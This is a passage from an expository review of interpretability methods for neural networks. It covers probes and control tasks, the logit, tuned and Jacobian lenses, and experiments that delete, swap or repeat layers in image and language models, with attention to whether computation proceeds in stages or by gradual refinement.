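A probe's capacity can change where a stage appears to occur, as the XOR example showed, and so can memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the effect of memorisation in ELMo, a recurrent language model that came before BERT.

Their control labels are random but consistent. Every word in the vocabulary draws one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cabinet" might count as a verb throughout and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can learn this only by recognising the word from its hidden state and memorising the tag. These are the results on ELMo's first layer:

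| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one learned random tags almost as well. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same size did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, a common way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

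The choice between accuracy and selectivity also changes which of ELMo's layers looks best for parts of speech. Linear probes were more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%). But with random tags they scored about six points lower on layer 2, which gave layer 2 the higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may lead on accuracy only because a probe can recognise individual words more easily there.

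This particularly affects the first step of the pipeline. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorises words will do well at tagging wherever word identity is easy to recover, which tends to be near the input. Cumulative scoring partly protects against this, because the first probe already has the word vectors and only improvements on its score count.

Control tasks also have limits. Pimentel and colleagues point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for such a task therefore only memorises each word's tag, whereas real tagging requires sensitivity to context. A probe could be bad at memorising and still be able to work out syntax by itself.

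*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that works through prompts. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, but another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain anything helpful for predicting labels that are random. These labels depend on the word, so a state that encodes the word does help predict them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they let someone transmit the labels, and reports that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

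A control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, so researchers have to choose it to suit the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether activation patching with a given state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

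### Averaging over sentences

A centre of gravity or an expected layer describes a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues also followed their probes through single sentences, where the order sometimes reverses. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the entity probe first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched between layers 3 and 7 to the correct label, an organisation, since the word refers to a team. The semantic-role probe had already labelled "toronto" as the one being "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, even though semantic roles come after entities in the pipeline.

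They conclude that BERT can revise low-level decisions using high-level information. The timing allows for that, but it doesn't show that the semantic role caused the revision. The word "playoffs" could have caused it without the semantic role.

Averages can mislead even when every sentence follows the same order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, looked at context length, the distance between the first and last words that a prediction involves. For most tasks, longer contexts led to higher expected layers, and the usual datasets for different tasks contain different mixtures of lengths. Some invented numbers show what can follow from this:

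| | Short contexts | Long contexts | Share of long contexts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | layer 3 | layer 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| Entities | layer 4 | layer 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

Dependencies come earlier at either length and later on average. (The averages assume that short and long examples contribute equal total gains.)

Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal for the same two tasks in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of context lengths, but a higher one if all the dependency examples had context lengths of nine or more and all the entity examples had context lengths of three to five. By varying the mixture of lengths for seven tasks, they could obtain 196 different orders. They reproduced the original results of Tenney and colleagues but dispute the interpretation.

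The remedy is to compare tasks at equal context length. When Slobodkin and colleagues matched the distribution of context lengths within pairs of tasks, the gap between the two tasks' expected layers shrank by 86% for one pair and grew more than fifty-fold for another. Context length is only one such factor, and they leave others to future work.

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that, for each sentence, assigns weights to BERT's layers and to the words. The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation above one layer in six of the ten tasks. Some of this variation came from the probe. On the swapped-words task, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one random starting point for training and 0.78 with another, even though BERT was the same.

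The words that GridLoc relied on were much more stable than the layers. It relied on the verb for tense and the subject noun for subject number at nearly every layer. The only exception was tree depth, where prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3, so words from a single step of the pipeline mattered at quite different depths. But GridLoc has its own recurrent network and classifier, so it may do some of the computation itself.

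Kongmanee applied the logit lens to a model other than BERT as it answered questions from several documents. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the correct answer first became the top prediction at about the usual layer but took many more layers to settle in that position. Averaging over prompts would hide this delay.

An average profile supports some conclusions. If a simple and selective probe recovers a property at layer 5 for nearly every input, the network needs no later layer to make that property available. If a second property reaches the same accuracy only at layer 12, it takes more layers to become equally easy to extract, at least for that mixture of inputs. But this doesn't show that the second property depends on the first. The network could produce the same averages by computing the two properties independently and in parallel, with the second taking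 more layers.

A single sentence can sometimes rule out that one step depends on another. If the network settled the role of "toronto" at layer 3, it can't have derived that role from an entity label that only became correct at layer 7, unless the correct label was already there in a form that the probe missed. Showing that one step does use the result of another requires intervening on the network, however many sentences follow the expected order.

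### Current language models

BERT reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words, whereas current assistants predict the next token from left to right. For these newer models, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites Skean and colleagues (2025), who found that intermediate layers often provide more useful representations for other tasks than the final layers.

This rise and fall differs from the steady improvement in ResNet-50, perhaps because the training objectives differ. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same label that the network was trained to output, so training favored making that label linearly separable at the last layer. A language model's last layer is used to predict the next token, and nothing in training requires it to keep sentence topic or parts of speech easy to extract. A curve that rises and then falls can therefore be explained without a late processing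 step. Cumulative scoring would barely show the fall, because the probe can still use the better layers below.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* also cites evidence that models such as Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones earlier in the network than older architectures did. If that is right, layer positions measured in BERT don't carry over to these newer models, even as a proportion of total depth.

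The pipeline nevertheless remains part of the accepted background. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes lower layers as specialising in word forms and local syntax, and higher layers in longer-range relations in meaning. It adds some evidence from sentences with deliberate errors, where grammatical errors usually make a model's hidden states look unusual at earlier layers than errors of meaning do. This fits the rough order. Violations of common sense, such as a grammatical sentence describing an unlikely event, often leave no such trace at any intermediate layer, so this method can't place them in the order.

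## Vocabulary lenses and the claim of gradual refinement

In 2019, probes suggested that BERT worked like a pipeline. A year later, the logit lens suggested that GPT-2 instead formed a rough prediction of the next token in its early layers and refined it in the remaining ones.

### What the logit lens found in GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens throughout the 48 layers of GPT-2. In the earliest layers the top tokens were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Then came shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or the right tone, and after them better ones, though some tokens skipped a phase. By the middle layers, the token that the model would finally choose usually ranked near the top. *interpreting GPT* connects this pattern with the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that treats the layers as repeated improvements to a guess.

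To measure the convergence, nostalgebraist used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions over the vocabulary:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects q when the tokens really follow p. When p was the model's final output and q was the lens reading, the divergence dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. After a single layer, the state already looked more like the output than like the input token. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 converts its input into predictions almost immediately and works on predictions in the remaining layers.

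Part of that impression came from using KL divergence, which isn't a distance because swapping the two distributions changes its value. The readings therefore don't trace a path from input to output. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the initial jump was far smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,257.

Some tokens also fitted the claim of gradual refinement badly. In a prompt that ended by repeating the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked first only in the very last layers.

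nostalgebraist also gave a reason to expect smooth curves that has nothing to do with guessing. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the size of a layer's update is proportional to its weights. A change of size 10 then costs 100 if one layer makes it, but only 10 if ten layers each make a tenth of it. Training therefore favours many small changes, whatever those changes are for.

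### Models where the lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, an open family of models with a similar design, and got almost nothing useful. Running each state through the model's last layer before decoding it helped only a little. Even with that extra step, Belrose and colleagues saw no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

On two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This almost never happened with GPT-2. The difference may come only from the coordinates that these models use.

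Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. Over a large sample of text, they averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item, and did the same for the model's final output. The two averages should match if the lens is unbiased. On GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models in the Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits.

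A bias this large makes it hard to read the lens as a record of changing beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs don't move in a direction that an observer can predict. If the lens always underrates the word "the" at layer 10, anyone who knows this can bet against the layer-10 reading and win on average.

### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues call the tuned lens's learned matrix A_l and constant b_l, taken together, a translator. To train it, they freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and adjust A_l and b_l to minimise

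average of KL(final output ‖ tuned lens reading at layer l)

Each translator initially leaves its input unchanged, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. It then trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. It learns to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning things the model hasn't learned.

For the largest GPT-2, a translator's matrix has about 2.6 million numbers, while separate output matrices for each layer would have 80 million each. Belrose and colleagues found that such output matrices took longer to train and often ended up worse.

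Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens by perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the true next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its perplexity fell smoothly from layer to layer. The tuned lens was also much less biased. Belrose and colleagues describe transformers in terms of iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small update to a prediction of the next token.

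A translator trained on one layer often works on others too. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's translator in Pythia 12B to the other layers and measured how much the loss rose. The rise was usually small, especially between neighbouring layers, and it was smaller where the hidden states had similar statistics (a rank correlation of −0.78). Transfer was not symmetric, because a few coordinates with very large values appear early in the network. The loss rose more when a translator trained on a layer with these coordinates was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

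Successful transfer means neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, so a researcher can compare their readings. It is weak evidence that the layers perform similar functions, because a residual layer that adds something small barely changes the coordinates, whether it has refined a guess or carried out a new step.

### Whether the model uses what the lens reads

A trained translator could rely on information that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a method they call causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction v, they set the state's component along v to its average over the dataset. The influence of v on a function f is then

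σ(v; f) = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

The search finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erased each direction in the model itself and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

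They also checked whether the lens reading and the final output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the part of the state spanned by the ten most influential directions and replaced it with the same part from another random input. The two outputs moved in more similar directions at later layers, and agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests make it unlikely that the translators derive their predictions from irrelevant features, but they don't show that the model represents a prediction at the layer being probed. If an intermediate result helps predict the output, both the lens and the later layers will rely on it, so erasing it will disturb both.

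### Smooth curves from separate steps

The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software describes a trained lens as showing the best prediction possible from a layer's state. This prediction can improve steadily while the network carries out quite different steps.

Imagine a three-layer network that has to name the capital of a country described in the prompt. The numbers here are invented.

| Layer | What the layer works out | Possible answers left | Lens's surprise at the right answer |
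|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is a capital city | 64 | 6 bits |
| 2 | The country is in Europe | 8 | 3 bits |
| 3 | Which country it is | 1 | 0 bits |

The curve falls in a straight line from 6 bits to 0, although each layer did a different job. The network didn't compute any candidate city until layer 3. A translator trained on layer 1 would map "capital city" to equal probabilities for 64 names, which would look like a vague guess.

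Training the translators also makes a rising loss curve unlikely, because each layer has its own translator, trained to make about the best prediction it can from that layer. If a layer preserves what an affine map could already extract and adds more, the best possible loss at the next layer can only stay the same or fall. A pipeline that keeps its intermediate results in the residual stream would therefore produce the same kind of curve.

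Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing examples with wrong answers. The accuracy of the lens reading peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. The later layers "refined" the prediction only in the sense that they brought it closer to the model's final answer, since they also moved it away from the correct one. This may be because the later layers do a separate job, such as copying the pattern in the examples.

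The other result concerns prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. In Pythia 12B, predictions tended to settle at later layers for questions that took the model longer to learn during training. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660. An estimate that converges sooner on easy questions would explain this, but so would a pipeline in which hard questions need more steps.

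### A test without a trained translator

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, tested refinement with the plain logit lens, so no translator could have produced the smoothness. They call their claim the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that a prediction forms in the residual stream and that each layer updates it in a direction that lowers the loss. (Researchers first developed the idea for image networks.)

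They gave GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version, 330 English idioms with the last word missing and asked for that word. After every layer, they computed the loss as

loss at layer l = −log p_l(correct word)

where p_l is the lens reading. The median loss fell almost monotonically through the network. This was true of the idioms that GPT-2 completed correctly and also of those it got wrong, so the layers tended to raise the probability of the right word even when another word won in the end.

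This answers the objection about trained translators, at least for GPT-2. But a median over hundreds of idioms can fall smoothly even if the right word jumps to the top abruptly in each one, say at layer 20 for one idiom and layer 35 for another. GPT-2 also belongs to the family on which the logit lens works best, so BLOOM or GPT-Neo would have been a harder test.

Brothers and colleagues also measured the final loss on the word that GPT-2 chose. It averaged 0.43 when the word was right and 1.91 when it was wrong, and it separated right from wrong completions with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The loss is a useful measure of confidence, but it comes from the last layer alone and doesn't show how the earlier layers arrived at that word.

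Even a perfect result would not rule out a pipeline, because the gradual-refinement hypothesis requires only that each layer lower the loss, and all three layers of the invented capital-city network do so.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that treats the later layers differently. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's output at that position and later ones.

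A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit change in one number of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues compute these tables on a thousand prompts and average them:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

where t is the position of the earlier state and t′ runs over that position and all later ones. The reading is

J-lens reading = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

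The logit lens is the special case in which J_l changes nothing.

The two toy networks from earlier show how the three lenses differ. One is a loop that halves the gap to 8, and the other has three layers that add 4, 2 and 1. Both hold 4 after one step and will output 7. If x is the value after the first step, the remaining steps compute 6 + x/4 in the loop, which has a slope of 1/4, and x + 3 in the layered network, which has a slope of 1.

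| Lens | What replaces the later layers | Reading for the loop | Reading for the three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Tuned lens | The affine map that best predicts the output | 7 | 7 |
| J-lens | Their average slope | 1 | 4 |

The J-lens forecasts poorly here because it drops the constants 6 and 3. But it is the only one of the three that distinguishes the networks, because a slope measures the effect of a very small intervention. In real models, researchers use the J-lens to rank words, so they rarely look at the slopes.

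Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In his example, a fitted map such as the tuned lens captures what the final layer usually contains when a model is representing basketball, including associations that the later layers have yet to compute. A slope shows which words the model would become more likely to output if its representation of basketball were slightly stronger.

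Gurnee and colleagues found that, on prompts requiring an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the answer. This matters to the case for refinement because a lens trained to predict the answer will mostly show the answer improving, even when the state also contains something else.

### Intermediate steps in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, all began to climb the J-lens ranking after the first third of the network. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. On that scale, 21 reached the top at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching gave the same order.

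This is hard to describe as one guess getting better, since 21 is not an approximation of 49. Nanda found the result persuasive but cautioned that the lens readings came from only some of the layers, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look.

For factual questions, the team changed the intermediate step directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" component of the state with an "ant" component, the answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

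The "spider" vector might have contained a bit of "8" all along. One piece of evidence against this is that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17%.

Other experiments distinguish what the lens can decode from what the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in four kinds of task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish.

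Sonnet 4.5 can also break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking each line's length. No number appeared in the lens while the model did this, and the count appeared only when the question required it.

### What the average slope measures

Nanda's contrast between slopes and fitted maps is not absolute. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical analysis from August 2026, show that the two coincide under certain conditions. Let h be a hidden state and y the average final state from that position onwards. The best linear prediction of y from h has the slope

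W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

If h follows a Gaussian distribution and y is a smooth function of h, this equals the average Jacobian exactly.

Whether the average slope matches the slope of the best-fitting line depends on how h is distributed. Suppose h is a single number and the later layers compute h³, whose slope at h is 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 because h³ equals h at both values.

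The theorem treats the final state as a function of the state at one position. In a transformer, the final state also depends, through attention, on the states at other positions, which are correlated with the state at that position. A Jacobian holds those other states fixed, but an ordinary regression doesn't, so the regression's estimate of one position's effect can include the effects of others. Nanda's distinction can therefore still apply to some extent even when the states are Gaussian.

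Yan and colleagues found that the linear approximation's errors in Qwen3-8B shrink closer to the output, which they offer as a reason why the J-lens fails in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the slopes' total size, and that the lens finds intermediate concepts better when it uses only the top 10% to 20% of positions.

One of their measurements is relevant to refinement, although they don't use it that way. Disturbances at early layers have a larger total effect on the final state than disturbances at late ones. In the toy loop, early disturbances have a smaller effect because more passes remain to absorb them. This difference is weak evidence against the idea that a network settles towards a fixed point. The comparison is rough, though, because hidden states usually grow with depth, so a disturbance of fixed size is a smaller fraction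 of a late state.

### Replications outside Claude

Nanda and two collaborators rebuilt the J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In multilingual tests, they successfully read and swapped concepts. The results for two-step facts were less clear, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, possibly, he thinks, because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. So the clearest example of ordered steps still comes from Claude.

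The J-lens has done worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In an informal comparison, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Next-token accuracy is a questionable test, since Gurnee and colleagues report that it is near zero for the J-lens through most of Claude's early layers. But the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should be good at. Too little data probably doesn't explain the result, because Nanda notes that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. The models tested were very small, and GPT-2 is unusually easy to interpret with the logit lens. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens is better for every model.

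### Reading phases from a lens

Lens curves have also led researchers to describe computation in stages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models working in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the English word for the right answer was more probable than the word in the language the prompt called for, but this order reversed near the output. They described three phases, in which the model's representations move from the input through a concept space closer to English and then to the output language.

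Nanda points out that such a result could come partly from the output matrix. A token's score depends on the length of its vector in that matrix as well as on how closely the hidden state points towards it. For example, if an English word's vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the state, the word scores 0.6. If its Chinese equivalent's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, that word scores 0.5. The English word ranks first even though the state points more directly at the Chinese word.

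An intervention gives better evidence. When Claude is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answers with the Chinese word for "big", and the J-lens shows the English word "big" in intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for English "big" with the one for "long", the answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". The English direction therefore affects the answer, though perhaps partly because it overlaps with the Chinese one. Nanda expects translated words to have similar vectors, and he suspects that models from Chinese developers use a mixture of the two languages.

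Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into three regions. The J-lens gives mostly noise up to about layer 38, then concepts that persist across many tokens, and from about layer 92, the token the model is about to output. The boundary at layer 38 is the less certain one because, as they acknowledge, the lens may fail in the layers before it. The errors that Yan and colleagues measured support this possibility.

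For that reason they looked for the boundary without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting state lay along the line between the states for the two unblended names. Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the early layers roughly preserved the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, the state was close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some threshold in the proportions.

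A loop with two fixed points could produce such a switch, since each pass would push the state towards the nearer one. The switch should then sharpen with every pass until it reached a limit. In Claude, it was about equally sharp from layer 38 to the end, which fits better with one group of layers determining the outcome and later layers preserving it.

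## Experiments that remove, reorder or repeat layers

If every layer of a network did a step that the next layer needed, deleting a layer or swapping two should make the network fail. Researchers were testing this on image classifiers by 2015 and later tested it on language models. Most layers proved surprisingly dispensable, which fits iterative refinement but has other possible explanations.

### Deleting layers from image networks

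Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design without residual connections, and the other was a 110-layer residual network made of 54 blocks. After training, they deleted one layer or block at a time. Deleting a block from the residual network removes the addition F_l(h_l) and sends the block's input straight to the next block.

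Veit and colleagues found that deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, and only removing blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. With ten blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. The researchers also swapped random pairs of blocks, and the error rose gradually as the order became more scrambled.

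VGG's collapse is weaker evidence that its layers do separate jobs than it looks. Without residual connections, nothing keeps a feature in the same channel from one layer to the next. Suppose layer 5 stores "has fur" in channel 12 and layer 6 only moves it to channel 90. Deleting layer 6 would give layer 7 the wrong value in channel 90, even though layer 6 computed nothing new.

For the residual network, Veit and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of paths. Two blocks give

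h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_0 + F_0(h_0))

The signal can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks make 2^n paths. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, and deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2^44. The paper compares this to an ensemble, a group of models that makes a joint prediction and still works if one is removed. During training, most of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

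Counting paths exaggerates how independent they are. In the formula, F_1 acts on the sum h_0 + F_0(h_0), and a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into one part per path. John Hewitt raised much the same problem with calling the residual stream linear. The deletion results still hold, but they don't show that the network contains 2^54 separate classifiers.

### Refinement as estimation

A block in the residual network can evidently cope with an input that lacks another block's contribution. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggest that this is because neighbouring blocks all estimate the same features. The first block after a change of image size makes a rough estimate, and the following blocks improve it. A new level of representation begins only at the next change of size. Let a_k be the value of one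 feature after block k, and A the value it is converging to. Their condition is

average over images of (a_k − A) = 0

The early estimates may be imprecise but should not be systematically too high or too low, so each later block's additions must average to zero across images.

They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer residual network. In the first three of its four groups of blocks, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The last group tended to underestimate.

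Blocks with separate jobs could pass this test too. A isn't directly observable, so the group's last output presumably has to stand in for it. For example, three blocks might each add +1 or −1 to a feature, depending on three unrelated properties of the image. The difference between the feature's current and final values averages zero throughout, and its standard deviation falls from 1.41 after the first block to 1 after the second and 0 after the third. The standard deviation falls because fewer additions remain, even though no block has improved on another's estimate.

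Greff and colleagues reject only the assumption that every layer is a new level of abstraction, not the idea of levels itself. Alain and Bengio probed a 50-layer residual network and found no consistent break in probe error where the image size changes, but probe error may be a poor measure of abstraction.

### Refinement as descent

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement by its effect on the loss. Let L(h) be the loss if the final classifier read the state h directly. For a small update F,

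L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

where the gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applying this to one block after another, from some state h_i to the final state h_N, gives

L(h_N) ≈ L(h_i) + F_i(h_i) · ∇L(h_i) + … + F_(N−1)(h_(N−1)) · ∇L(h_(N−1))

Training lowers the left side, so it encourages each update to point against the gradient. A block then does something like a step of gradient descent, but on the hidden state instead of the weights.

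They measured the direction of the updates, their size, and the effect of deleting single blocks in four residual networks:

| Measurement | Early blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between update and gradient | Negative | Negative, and more so in the deeper networks |
| Size of the update relative to the state | Up to twice as large as the state | Much smaller |
| Effect of deleting a block | Sometimes catastrophic | Usually minimal |

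The large differences between early and late blocks appeared only in the two networks that had no extra convolution layers between groups of blocks. In the other two, these extra layers seem to make the large changes in representation. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that a residual network learns new representations mostly in its early layers and refines them in its later ones.

A negative cosine is a fairly weak sign of refinement, though. In the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine was around −0.1, so the part of the update pointing against the gradient was only about a tenth as long as the whole update. The rest had no first-order effect on the loss. Separate steps that each lower the loss would also produce negative cosines, just as they can produce a smooth lens curve.

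Running a block again is a more direct test. The team ran the last block of the 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. This made the activations explode, so the team scaled down the block's output. Accuracy then rose from 43% to 53% on about 51 test images that the network had narrowly classified correctly or incorrectly, a gain of about five images. Loss on the whole test set got worse.

They also trained a 110-layer network in which the later blocks of each group shared weights. It did badly until each repetition had its own normalisation settings. Its test error was then 6.62%. An ordinary network with about as many parameters had an error of 6.99%, and an ordinary 110-layer network, with three times as many parameters, had 6.13%. The late blocks can therefore share most of their function with a small loss of accuracy.

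### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar experiments on eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each layer with its neighbour, without retraining. They then measured how often the altered model ranked the same next token first as the original did.

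The models reportedly kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions when a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

An altered model that agrees with the original on 95% of single tokens can still differ greatly from it over a longer text. If disagreements were independent, it would match the original on 20 tokens in a row only 36% of the time, and almost never if agreement were 72%.

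The way two neighbouring layers divide the work affects what each intervention should do:

| Relation between the layers | Deleting one | Swapping them |
|---|---|---|
| Both refine the same estimate | The estimate gets slightly worse | Little change |
| Either layer alone is enough | No change | No change |
| They do unrelated jobs | Only inputs that need the missing job suffer | Little change |
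| The second needs the first one's result | The second fails | The second runs too early and fails |

The results count against a strict chain in which each middle layer depends on the layer just below it. They fit well with layers refining the output of earlier layers, but also with layers being redundant or doing unrelated jobs. Averaging over ordinary text makes unrelated jobs especially hard to notice. If a layer matters for one token in fifty, deleting it changes the top prediction at most 2% of the time, even if the model can't do some particular task without it.

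Swapping neighbouring layers also can't test dependencies between layers that are further apart. If layer 10 produces an intermediate result and layer 16 uses it, no single swap of neighbours puts them in the wrong order. In Claude's arithmetic, 42 reached the top of the J-lens about eight layers after 21, so these intermediate results could survive every such swap.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes, the logit lens and measurements of individual neurons, and proposed that language models work in four stages:

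| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation (first layers) | Join pieces of words and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting these layers does great harm |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Work out features of meaning | Probes for word meaning improve, while the logit lens stays uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
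| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The evidence for the first stage includes an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, in words such as "refurbishments". For the second stage, the team trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "river bank" and "robbed bank". These probes did best in the middle layers.

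The boundary between the second and third stages is less well supported. To find neurons that promote particular tokens, Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix. This relies on the same assumption as the logit lens, so the apparent start of prediction halfway through the network may partly reflect a change of coordinates.

In another experiment, they ran each of five consecutive layers twice (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its predictions more certain, and repeating those at around 80% to 90% of its depth also improved benchmark scores. This supports the proposed sharpening stage, although greater certainty alone doesn't make a prediction better.

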